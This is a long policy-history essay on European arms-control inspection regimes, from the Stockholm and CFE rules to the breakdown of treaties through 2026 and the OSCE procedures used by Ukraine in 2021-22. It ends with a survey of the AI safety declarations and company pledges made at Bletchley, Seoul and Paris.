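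That decision probably made it harder for the Soviet military to oppose inspectors on principle the following year, but there is no comparable evidence that Stockholm shaped the terms of the INF Treaty. The Stockholm rules excluded inspectors from military installations and limited inspections to 48 hours, so the INF negotiators had to work out for themselves how to open missile bases to inspection and station foreign inspectors at a factory gate for thirteen years.

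## How the inspection regimes broke down, 1993–2026

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a year before the CFE Treaty took effect. The treaty had set equal ceilings for two groups of states, and most members of the eastern group soon wanted to join the western alliance. Inspections still continued for years. Between 2007 and 2026 the main agreements broke down one after another, and each time Russia and the Western governments gave different reasons.

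### The CFE Treaty and its unratified successor

The CFE Treaty first ran into trouble in the Caucasus, where it limited Russia's heavy equipment. Russia exceeded those limits when it went to war in Chechnya in 1994, and later exceeded the revised limits the parties agreed to in 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. At a 1999 summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with national ones and let new countries join. Russia also pledged at the summit to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

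NATO governments would not ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept that pledge. Al Jazeera's *Russia formally pulls out of Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that Russia thought this condition was wrong. Russia ratified the treaty in 2004. By the end of 2007 it had left most of its bases in Georgia, but it still had troops in Moldova against the Moldovan government's wishes.

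The old treaty therefore stayed in force, and it fitted Europe less well every year. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, yet the treaty still counted their tanks in the same group as Russia's. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 without ever having signed it, so it set no limit on what the alliance could station there. Chronicle.lu's *Russia formally withdraws from key post-Cold War European armed forces treaty* quotes Russian officials accusing NATO members of "openly circumventing" the group limits. Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* reports that Russian officials also objected to planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections.

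Russia's complaint about the treaty's structure was sound, and NATO members had acknowledged this by signing the 1999 text. They also had a principle to defend in Moldova, since CFE does not allow a state to station forces in another country without its consent. But fewer than 2,000 Russian soldiers were there, and the dispute over them helped to end inspections across the continent. Suspension did little for Russia, because NATO members held far fewer tanks than the treaty allowed and Russia gave up its right to inspect them.

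In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Russia halted its remaining participation in 2015 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. By then its foreign ministry's grievances included Finland's entry into NATO. NATO members suspended the treaty the same day. In a statement quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European conventional armed forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal*, they said that abiding by it while Russia did not "would be unsustainable". The Russian ministry called any arms control agreement with NATO members "impossible" for the time being, according to the state news agency TASS (2023).

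### Missiles, flights and warheads

The INF Treaty permanently banned the missiles it covered but allowed inspections for only thirteen years, until 2001. In 2014 American officials publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, and no one had the right to inspect it. Russian officials denied the charge. In January 2019 they displayed the missile's canister in Moscow and said its range was just under 500 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing with some justification that a display could not establish the missile's range.

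Russia in turn accused the United States of violations, saying that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected both claims. American officials also disliked a treaty that left China free to build such missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

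The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty after a dispute over flight routes. The United States objected that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept them away from the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia replied that a long Polish flight over Kaliningrad had disrupted civil aviation, and that the United States also restricted flights. The United States left in November 2020. Around that time, Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with Washington. Dissatisfied with their answers, it announced in January 2021 that it was starting its own withdrawal. By April the United States had decided to retire its observation aircraft, and a State Department memo argued against rejoining, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, April 2-9, 2021* (2021). Russia left in December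 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

The remaining treaty, New START (2010), limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

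Russia had offered to keep New START's main limits in place. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, and Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, attributed this preference to a wish to use spare American nuclear capacity (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

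In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Soviet diplomats used to offer declarations of this kind instead of accepting inspectors.

### Why nobody could update the Vienna Document

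The Vienna Document survived, with new editions in 1994, 1999 and 2011. The OSCE states were then supposed to reissue it every five years, but they have not done so. Davis counts four agreed amendments that states apply but have not added to the document, including one on advance notice of some exercises below the notification threshold.

Russia and Western governments both wanted to revise the Vienna Document, but at different times. Russia repeatedly proposed a revision before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments began to favor a revision and Russia stopped supporting one. In October 2019 a group of states proposed a full revision, which included a special inspection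 for alarming situations. The Czech delegation told the OSCE that 34 states supported the proposal by April 2021. But changes to the document require consensus, and a Russian diplomat had said that even a technical reissue "makes no sense amid confrontation", according to TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*.

PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, explains that Russia first wanted a comprehensive settlement, including normal military relations with NATO and new talks on conventional forces. Soviet negotiators had insisted on much the same condition in the 1950s. Western governments had set a condition of their own before 2014, when they held back over CFE.

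### Staying below the threshold

Since 1992 states have had to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. According to Davis, NATO members complained that Russia kept avoiding this by dividing large exercises into smaller ones and calling some without warning. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad, a successor to the 1981 exercise. Western officials put the true number several times higher because they counted simultaneous exercises elsewhere in Russia, which Russian officials treated as separate. Soviet inspectors had raised the same question about American troops at Iron Forge thirty years earlier.

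States did not have to divide an exercise into parts to avoid giving advance notice if they called it without warning, because the Stockholm rules made an exception for surprise alerts. Russia relied on this exception on 26 February 2014, when President Vladimir Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next morning, soldiers without insignia seized the parliament in Crimea.

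The inspection quota was another weak point. Each state still had to accept only three inspections a year, although 56 others could now request them. Governments tended to request inspections early, before others used up the quota, so it might be full before the big autumn exercises. Russia could then refuse a fourth request without breaking any rule.

The thresholds are also poorly suited to modern war. They cover troops, tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery, which an army needs to take ground. A state could prepare an attack with long-range missiles, drones and warships without reaching any of them. Richter argues in his history for the OSCE that the observation thresholds and inspection quotas date from the large armies of the Cold War and need adapting.

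### Ukraine asks for an explanation, 2021

The 1990 procedure for questioning unusual military activity requires an answer within 48 hours and has no numerical threshold. Russia had already refused to cooperate with it once, in April 2014, when it said it was doing nothing unusual near Ukraine and stayed away from the joint meeting, according to a statement in Johnson's Russia List.

Ukraine used the procedure against Russia in April 2021 and February 2022. The table combines Davis's chronology with government statements from the time.

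| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's request | 7 April | 11 February |
| Russia's written reply | Short and general | Some hours late, without the data requested |
| Meeting with the government responsible | 10 April: 39 states, Russia absent | 15 February: 44 states, Russia absent |
| Meeting of all states | 14 April: Russia attended | 18 February: Russia absent |
| Inspection in Russia | Swiss team accepted in May | Latvian team refused in January |
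| What followed | Partial withdrawal | Invasion on 24 February |

Russia at least argued its case in 2021. Its delegation told the OSCE meeting on 14 April that the troops were finishing routine winter training on Russian soil, on too small a scale to require notice. It said the level of detail in its replies had matched the credibility of Ukraine's requests. It argued that the truly unusual activity was Ukraine's own war in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russia had backed separatists since 2014. It said Ukraine had up to 70,000 troops there and in seven years had neither given notice nor invited observers. The delegation also pointed to Defender Europe 2021, which it called NATO's largest exercise in 25 years.

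The point about the Donbas had some basis, because it is debatable how rules designed for exercises apply to a war on a state's own territory. But it gave no information about how many Russian troops had arrived or when they would leave. The argument about scale was weaker, because the procedure sets no minimum number of troops. It covers any activity that is unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant, as the British delegation said in the UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*. The US Mission to the OSCE's *Russia’s Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (2021) cites a total of 300,000 servicemen for the recent activity, given later by the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov. He may have been including exercises far from Ukraine, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with routine training too small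 to announce.

Russia withdrew some of the troops from late April and then let Swiss inspectors visit the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near the Ukrainian border. Only OSCE governments have seen the inspectors' report. The Russian delegation had already said that the possibilities of the procedure "have been exhausted", according to OSCE (2021).

### February 2022

Russia began building up its forces again in November 2021. In January 2022 it refused a Latvian inspection in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, reportedly because of Covid-19. On 11 February Ukraine asked for a detailed explanation of Russian activity near its borders and in Crimea.

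Suspilne's *The Foreign Ministry explained why they do not consider Russia's letter* reports that the Russian letter arrived a few hours after the deadline, made various accusations against Ukraine and included a note that it was not part of the procedure. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave its reasons a few days later, saying it could have ignored the request because Ukraine had described Crimea as temporarily occupied. It also said that the procedure did not apply because Russia was doing nothing "unusual", and that Russia would not attend any meetings. According to Interfax's *Russia not to take part in OSCE consultations requested by Ukraine*, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko added that Russia took such mechanisms seriously and would not let others misuse them.

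On 18 February 2022, Sweden's delegate objected that if a government could decide for itself that its activity was normal, no other state could ever make it explain anything. The statement appears in the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), which also contains Ukraine's estimate that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the border and in Crimea. The American estimate was 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, but it also counted troops in Belarus, internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. States must give advance notice of activities involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

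When the three Baltic states asked Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia, it replied that the exercise was below the threshold. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reports that Estonian officials called this reply "insufficient". Belarus did attend the consultations, and on 14 February it and Ukraine agreed to let each other observe their exercises. Ten days later Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus, so taking part in confidence-building did not keep Belarusian territory from serving as a base for the attack.

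### Warning without prevention

Davis concludes that the Vienna Document let governments draw attention to the build-up but not reverse it. Even the warning came more from satellites and intelligence services, which supplied the troop estimates, than from Russia's disclosures. The procedure added a set of precise questions, which 44 governments saw Russia decline to answer. In the days before the invasion, Russian officials announced that some units were going home. The European Union and the United States asked Russia to host a visit to the areas of concern, which would have been an easy way to prove that the units were leaving.

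The refusal was still ambiguous evidence. Russia had also boycotted meetings in 2014 and 2021, and no full-scale invasion had followed, so a government watching in February 2022 could reasonably think that none would follow this time. On 25 January, Ukraine's defence minister had said there was no reason to expect a full-scale invasion that day, because Russia had not formed the strike force for it. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Czechoslovakia in 1968.

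If Russia had answered every question truthfully except about its intentions, Ukraine would have had more accurate figures and perhaps more time to prepare, but the troops would still have been there. Confidence-building measures can prevent a war that would start because one side misreads the other's exercise. They help much less against a government that has decided to attack, because such a government gains only from reassuring its target falsely. Davis draws the same lesson from the wars in Georgia in 2008, eastern Ukraine from 2014 and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020.

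### What still operates in late 2026

The Vienna Document remains politically binding on all 57 OSCE states, and many of them still exchange data and visit one another's forces. But it has almost stopped working between Russia and the West. In January 2023 Russia announced that it would not supply the yearly information on its armed forces, Mamul.am reports. According to Graef (2025), EU and NATO states no longer carry out inspections in Russia or Belarus, under a policy of "no business as usual", and the OSCE's forum for military security is paralysed because its members cannot reach consensus.

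The Open Skies Treaty continues without the United States and Russia, the two countries whose territory mattered most. The CFE Treaty also formally exists, but the NATO members have suspended it and Russia has withdrawn. The INF Treaty and New START have ended. A modest 1988 agreement has outlasted both. Under it, the United States and Russia notify each other of launches of long-range ballistic missiles. The agreement does not depend on New START, and when Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would continue the notifications.

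OSCE foreign ministers met in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December 2026. Russia and Belarus called on the NATO and EU states to remove the root causes of Europe's security crisis, according to the Russian magazine Profil. Yulia Zhdanova, who heads the Russian delegation to the military talks in Vienna, questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). Sputnik's Chinese edition reported that she called an OSCE role in verification absolutely unacceptable after the experience of the organization's monitoring mission in Ukraine. She was discussing who should verify a future agreement on conventional forces, although her ministry had called any such agreement with NATO members impossible three years earlier.

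## Which conditions made inspection possible

Soviet leaders refused to admit foreign inspectors for about thirty years, then agreed to admit them at a single Politburo meeting in August 1986. Most of the usual explanations do not fit that timing well, because they rely on developments that began earlier. Satellites had been photographing Soviet bases since the 1960s, the CSCE had been meeting since 1973, and NATO had presented its draft in January 1984.

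Cathleen Fisher, in a chapter of Krepon's *A Handbook of Confidence Building Measures For Regional Security* (1993), lists the conditions that negotiators and analysts have credited. They range from shared religion and stable governments to civilian control of the armed forces and the presence of nuclear weapons. She notes that nobody had established which were essential and which only helped. One way to find out is to look at other negotiations where some of these conditions held but the governments did not agree on inspection.

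### The least access that works and the most that is safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments find it hard to agree on inspection. A state that limits its arms has to let its rival see enough to be sure it is not cheating. But inspectors who can see that much usually also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, which their government could use in a war.

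Suppose *a* is the amount of access, from 0 (the host admits nobody) to 1 (inspectors may go anywhere at any time). Let *m* be the minimum access that makes cheating not worth the risk. Let *s* be the safe maximum, beyond which the inspecting side would learn so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the host than to keep the agreement. The two governments need a level of access for which

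*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *s*

If *m* is greater than *s*, there is no such level, because any access that would satisfy the inspecting state would endanger the host.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In simplified form, a government has no reason to cheat if

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance that others discover the cheating in time, *L* is what the government loses if the agreement then collapses, and *G* is what it expects to gain. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough. If *G* rises to 30, the chance has to be three in four, and inspectors need more access to achieve it.

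In Coe and Vaynman's model, governments could always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing harmful. However strong the temptation to cheat, governments could keep increasing access until cheating was no longer worthwhile, even if detection was never certain. Coe and Vaynman therefore do not think that fear of cheating can by itself explain why arms control is rare, and they identify the harm that inspection might do as the obstacle.

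Inspectors need more access when the things they are looking for are small, quick to make or easily mistaken for civilian goods. A state can safely allow less access when it keeps other secrets nearby, especially if it is secretive in general. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed far more access than the government could safely allow, so no agreement was possible. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But he also lived there, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

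### Testing the idea on troop exercises

Coe and Vaynman write about limits on arms, but the same test works for the Stockholm rules, which did not limit arms. The rules required states to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more. A commander who evaded this requirement would have had to keep thousands of soldiers and their vehicles in open country for days, and four inspectors with a helicopter and 48 hours could detect this without entering a barracks. The inspectors would also see how well the troops were trained, which was useful to their government but unlikely to decide a war. The minimum access needed to detect evasion was therefore low enough, and the maximum a state could safely allow with sensitive points closed was high enough, to leave room for an agreement.

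Inspection was feasible for questions that visitors could answer by looking. Other questions about the same troops would require sensitive information. Inspectors would need the staff's plans and private interviews with officers to establish that an alert had really surprised a division, and these would also show how quickly the army could go to war. They might need orders from headquarters to decide whether neighbouring units belonged to a single exercise, the point in dispute at Iron Forge. They would need a government's war plans to learn whether it meant to attack, and it would not hand those over.

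Even then, experts disagreed about how much access was enough. Darilek thinks three inspections a year in each state may have been too few to prevent a misunderstanding, let alone a surprise attack. Some analysts feared that an attacker could prepare within the rules, undergo several inspections and still achieve surprise. Others thought the risk of detection would deter anyone from trying.

A state that broke the Stockholm rules also had fairly little to lose. The rules did not let any country spend less on weapons, so if they collapsed, the state would mainly have lost other countries' notices of their exercises and some goodwill. That was probably enough to deter violations in peacetime, when hiding an exercise gained little, but not enough to deter a government about to start a war.

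### Agreements without inspectors

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did not need inspectors because each navy could watch the other without permission. It also did not depend on neutral brokers or a reformer in Moscow, where Brezhnev was in power.

In the naval treaties they signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the great powers relied on the fact that a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary". Talks on land and air forces failed. Conscription allowed an army to grow quickly, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked the limits. British ministers opposed inspection because Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and they feared that if France found out, it would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against German attack.

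The Stockholm negotiators avoided this problem by not limiting the size of armies. Inspectors had to find out only how many troops were in a particular area that week, not how many reservists the Soviet Union could call up.

Satellites later made some forces on land as easy to watch as battleships. According to Coe and Vaynman, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of missiles and bombers in 1964 because they could not verify it without inspectors, whom neither side really wanted. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the two governments signed the SALT I agreements without on-site inspection. Satellites could therefore replace inspectors as well as show them where to go. In sixteen of the eighteen Stockholm inspections in 1987 and 1988, however, the teams visited activities that the host had announced, so they already knew from the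 notices where to go.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI, revisits the test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. Opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and both sides of the debate chose the assumptions that suited them. In the end the governments left underground tests out of the treaty.

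If Grinevsky remembers correctly, Khrushchev's secret instructions in 1960 allowed for seven inspections. In 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, but Khrushchev was offering only three, although seismology had not become less accurate. A Soviet leader willing to admit inspectors was therefore not enough for an agreement, because both governments also had to accept the same terms at the same time.

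The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and still has no standing system of verification. Soviet opposition to inspectors could explain this at first, but not after Moscow changed its position in 1986. Daley draws on a comparison of biological weapons with missiles in fixed silos from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological agent, perhaps in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. Daley adds that later negotiations on a verification protocol also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. In 1991 the American government itself opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence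 programme, even though it had learned of an enormous Soviet weapons programme.

In Vienna, the two alliances negotiated on force reductions from 1973 to 1989 without signing a treaty. They had a permanent forum, satellites, a largely united NATO and, for the last four years, Gorbachev in power. Mutz writes that the talks were still where they had started after the Final Act had been concluded. The absence of neutral states does not seem to explain the failure, because the CFE talks also excluded them and produced a treaty in twenty months. A more promising explanation is that delegates to the earlier talks bargained mainly over numbers of soldiers and never agreed on how many the Warsaw Pact already had in central Europe. CFE instead set ceilings on tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier to count. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet leaders also wanted cuts much more by 1989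 than they had in the 1970s.

### What changed in Moscow

Gorbachev's rise to power is the change that best fits the timing of the 1986 decision, and it helps explain why the Soviets judged more access to be safe than before. Coe and Vaynman find, from memoirs and accounts of Politburo discussions, that political leaders came to see the military's resistance to inspectors mainly as a way of hiding waste and incompetence. The leaders thought inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely affect the balance of power. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet side had mostly been trying to conceal its weaknesses and inadequacies. British ministers in the early 1930s had also wanted to hide weakness, but they thought exposure would endanger the country's alliances.

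American officials also reconsidered how much access they needed. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, they demanded inspections anywhere at any time. They then realised they could not accept the same for sensitive American factories, and the CIA even recommended giving up inspections. In the second round they proposed continuous access to a single Soviet factory. They also developed a sensor that could identify missiles of the banned type leaving the factory without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the arrangement good enough.

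This theory risks being circular. If the safe level of access is whatever leaders believe it to be, one can explain any agreement afterwards by saying that they must have thought the risk small. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by looking for evidence of how officials judged the risk at the time. Their theory is compatible with the explanation that credits Gorbachev, since it identifies the judgment that had to change and his leadership helps to explain why it did.

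Gorbachev also had the authority to act on that judgment, as Akhromeyev discovered at the Politburo. Fisher cites the foreign policy scholar Richard Haass, who lists four conditions for settling a conflict. Both sides must prefer an agreement to none, their leaders must be able to make one, the terms must be acceptable at home, and both sides must accept the negotiating process. Observers often recognise such conditions only once the parties have agreed, which is the weakness of this approach.

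Economic pressure is harder to connect to the decision. The CIA estimated in 1978 that military spending took 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet national output, and independent scholars estimated 15 to 17 per cent by the late 1980s. This gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to want fewer weapons, but the Stockholm rules did not remove any. The economy had also long been weak, yet Soviet leaders had not admitted inspectors earlier. Fry reports the American ambassador Warren Zimmermann's view that Brezhnev's government had already let its allies turn to the West for goods and technology it could not supply. Soviet leaders may have hoped in 1986 that Stockholm would lead to talks on real cuts, and so to savings, but in Grinevsky's account the Politburo argued about security and treason.

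### What the conference contributed

Mutz argues that the CSCE depended on earlier settlements of the disputes over Poland's western frontier, East Germany's statehood and Berlin. These agreements help explain why the conference could take place, but not why it produced inspections. By 1986 the Soviet Union had held its declaration on frontiers for eleven years and did not need to admit inspectors to keep it. The INF Treaty brought much more intrusive inspections without a comparable bargain over borders.

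The promise of trade is an even weaker explanation, because trade declined. According to Mutz, the main Western industrial countries accounted for almost a third of the Soviet-led economic bloc's foreign trade in 1975 but less than a fifth by 1988. He attributes the decline mostly to economic causes, such as the eastern countries' debts and shortage of exports the West wanted, but also to Western limits on technology sales.

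The link with human rights kept Western governments interested in the conference but also took up much of its time. Meetings on human rights in Ottawa in 1985 and on human contacts in Bern in 1986 both ended without an agreed document. If Barry was right that the American veto in Bern put pressure on the Soviet negotiators in Stockholm, the link helped as a negotiating tactic. That does not mean the Soviet Union accepted inspection in exchange for anything on human rights.

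Neutral and non-aligned states mattered most in the early years. Fry gives them great credit for the compromises on human rights and freer movement that made the Final Act possible. They had less influence on inspection, and the INF and CFE negotiators managed without neutral brokers.

The Western draft was more important to the final result and was the source of most of the Stockholm measures. But according to Mutz, the delegates settled most of the substance only in the last two months. NATO had been fairly united behind the Western proposals throughout, so its unity cannot explain the breakthrough, though it did mean that the delegates had a detailed text to work from when the Politburo changed its position.

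The CSCE schedule gave the negotiators a deadline, since Soviet leaders needed a result before the review meeting in Vienna that autumn. The force-reduction talks had no such deadline and could continue for years.

### Did confidence-building only follow political change?

Sceptics argue that the measures resulted from better relations and contributed little to them. Darilek notes that the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, the Helsinki measures followed the détente of the early 1970s, and the agreements of the late 1980s followed Gorbachev's rise. He concludes that the negotiations did not produce fundamental political change in Europe, and that the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements had little to do with the revolutions there. He thinks force reductions owed far more to those revolutions.

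Marie-France Desjardins goes further in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, arguing that enthusiasts have oversold the idea and underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreements. In her view, confidence-building takes as much effort and is as likely to fail as other ways of managing relations between states, but achieves far less. Other critics add that it doesn't address the causes of a conflict, and that governments may come to treat it as a condition for more important talks. Soviet and Western diplomats had seen similar conditions imposed, since each side had at times refused to discuss one subject until it got its way on another.

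Cold War confidence-building measures did not necessarily create confidence. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little sign that they led participants to believe in one another's good intentions. Mutz warns that the CSCE's effects are especially hard to isolate because every recommendation required further decisions by national governments, which might have acted the same way without the CSCE.

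Some of the chronology is evidence against the sceptics' view. Brezhnev accepted a zone reaching to the Urals in February 1981, while Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Soviet leaders were pressuring Poland. The Madrid mandate, which required measures to be verifiable, came in September 1983, eighteen months before Gorbachev took office. An analysis in War on the Rocks likewise concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as better ones. Krepon (1998) argues that confidence-building measures helped to prevent hostilities in South Asia and the Middle East without political reconciliation, though it is hard to know what would have happened there without them.

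These earlier agreements largely determined what Gorbachev's change of policy could produce in 1986. The delegates already had an agreed zone, a mandate, working groups and NATO's detailed proposals, so they could adopt a document less than seven weeks after the Politburo's decision. Without this preparation, even a more willing Soviet government might have spent years arguing about where the rules should apply, as its predecessors had done. The earlier texts also limited the result, because Gorbachev's new policy added nothing the mandate had left out.

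The contribution of habit is less certain. Darilek thinks that exchanging notices got secretive armies used to telling others about their activities. He thinks this routine could matter more than the information itself, which foreign intelligence services often had already. He also credits the talks with keeping communication open during the crises of the early 1980s. But Warsaw Pact governments had sent notices for eleven years without becoming noticeably more willing to admit inspectors. The habit may have made the rules easier to carry out after 1986, but there is little evidence that it influenced the decision to accept them.

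Darilek also suggests that confidence-building is most useful early in a political thaw. It needs some political will on both sides, but once relations have improved greatly, governments may lose interest. In the CFE talks, NATO proposed limits on exercises and on taking equipment out of storage. The negotiators ran short of time and dropped these proposals, and with the Soviet threat fading, few governments thought them urgent.

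### The conditions graded

The grades below concern whether governments could agree to inspection, not whether they later kept the agreement. A condition graded "necessary" may not have been sufficient on its own, and because there are so few cases, even the firmest grades are judgments.

| Condition | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access that can reveal a serious violation without exposing the host to unacceptable harm | Necessary | Missing for biological weapons and in Iraq; present for large troop exercises |
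| Leaders willing and able to overrule military objections | Necessary | The Politburo had to overrule Akhromeyev; Khrushchev's willingness alone had not been enough |
| Large objects that are easy to recognise and count | Helpful | They reduce the access needed; the nuclear testing treaties eventually allowed inspection of a harder subject |
| Detailed proposals from a united West | Helpful | They allowed a quick agreement in 1986 but had not produced one in the previous two and a half years |
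| A standing forum with review meetings | Helpful | The CSCE provided a mandate and a deadline; the Vienna force talks failed despite meeting for over fifteen years |
| Settled borders | Helpful | They made the CSCE possible, but Soviet leaders refused inspection for another eleven years |
| Brokerage by neutral states | Helpful | Important in 1975; absent from the INF and CFE talks |
| Satellites | Helpful | They made concealment riskier, but inspectors mostly visited announced activities |
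| Concessions on trade | Unproven | East–West trade had declined in importance by the time the Soviet Union accepted inspection |
| Concessions on human rights | Unproven | They helped to sustain the conference, with no clear exchange for inspection |
| Economic pressure on the Soviet Union | Unproven | It favoured cuts in weapons, which Stockholm did not require |
| Trust built through earlier notices | Unproven | Eleven years of notices brought little visible change in Soviet attitudes to inspectors |

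## AI safety declarations and company pledges, 2023–2026

Governments first declared a common concern about frontier AI in November 2023, and nearly everything large groups of them have agreed to since has also been a declaration. The companies that build the models have promised more than governments have, and some of their promises are now law in the European Union and two American states. However, those laws give no country the right to check what happens in another.

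### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined its declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse the most capable models or lose control of them, and lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

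The governments promised little about their own conduct beyond identifying shared risks, developing policies that might differ from country to country, and supporting a network of safety research. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to test them, and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments did not specify which models this covered, when developers should act or whom developers should tell. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, mostly as a qualification. A government could honour the text without giving any information to another government.

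Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured commitments from sixteen companies, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, as well as G42 from the Middle East and Zhipu.ai from China. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that their main promise was not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

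Under this pledge, companies that had not yet published a safety framework, a document explaining how they would measure their models' risks, were to do so before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But each company would set its own limits, run or commission the tests and decide whether the results were acceptable.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. These commitments overlap considerably with the Seoul text, but the two groups of companies had no arrangement for comparing results.

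### Paris and New Delhi

By the Seoul deadline in February 2025, the hosts of the AI Action Summit in Paris had shifted the focus to investment and adoption. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, described discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". People who wanted to present the companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

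The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that fifty-eight countries signed the Paris declaration, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* gives different reasons for the two refusals. British officials thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

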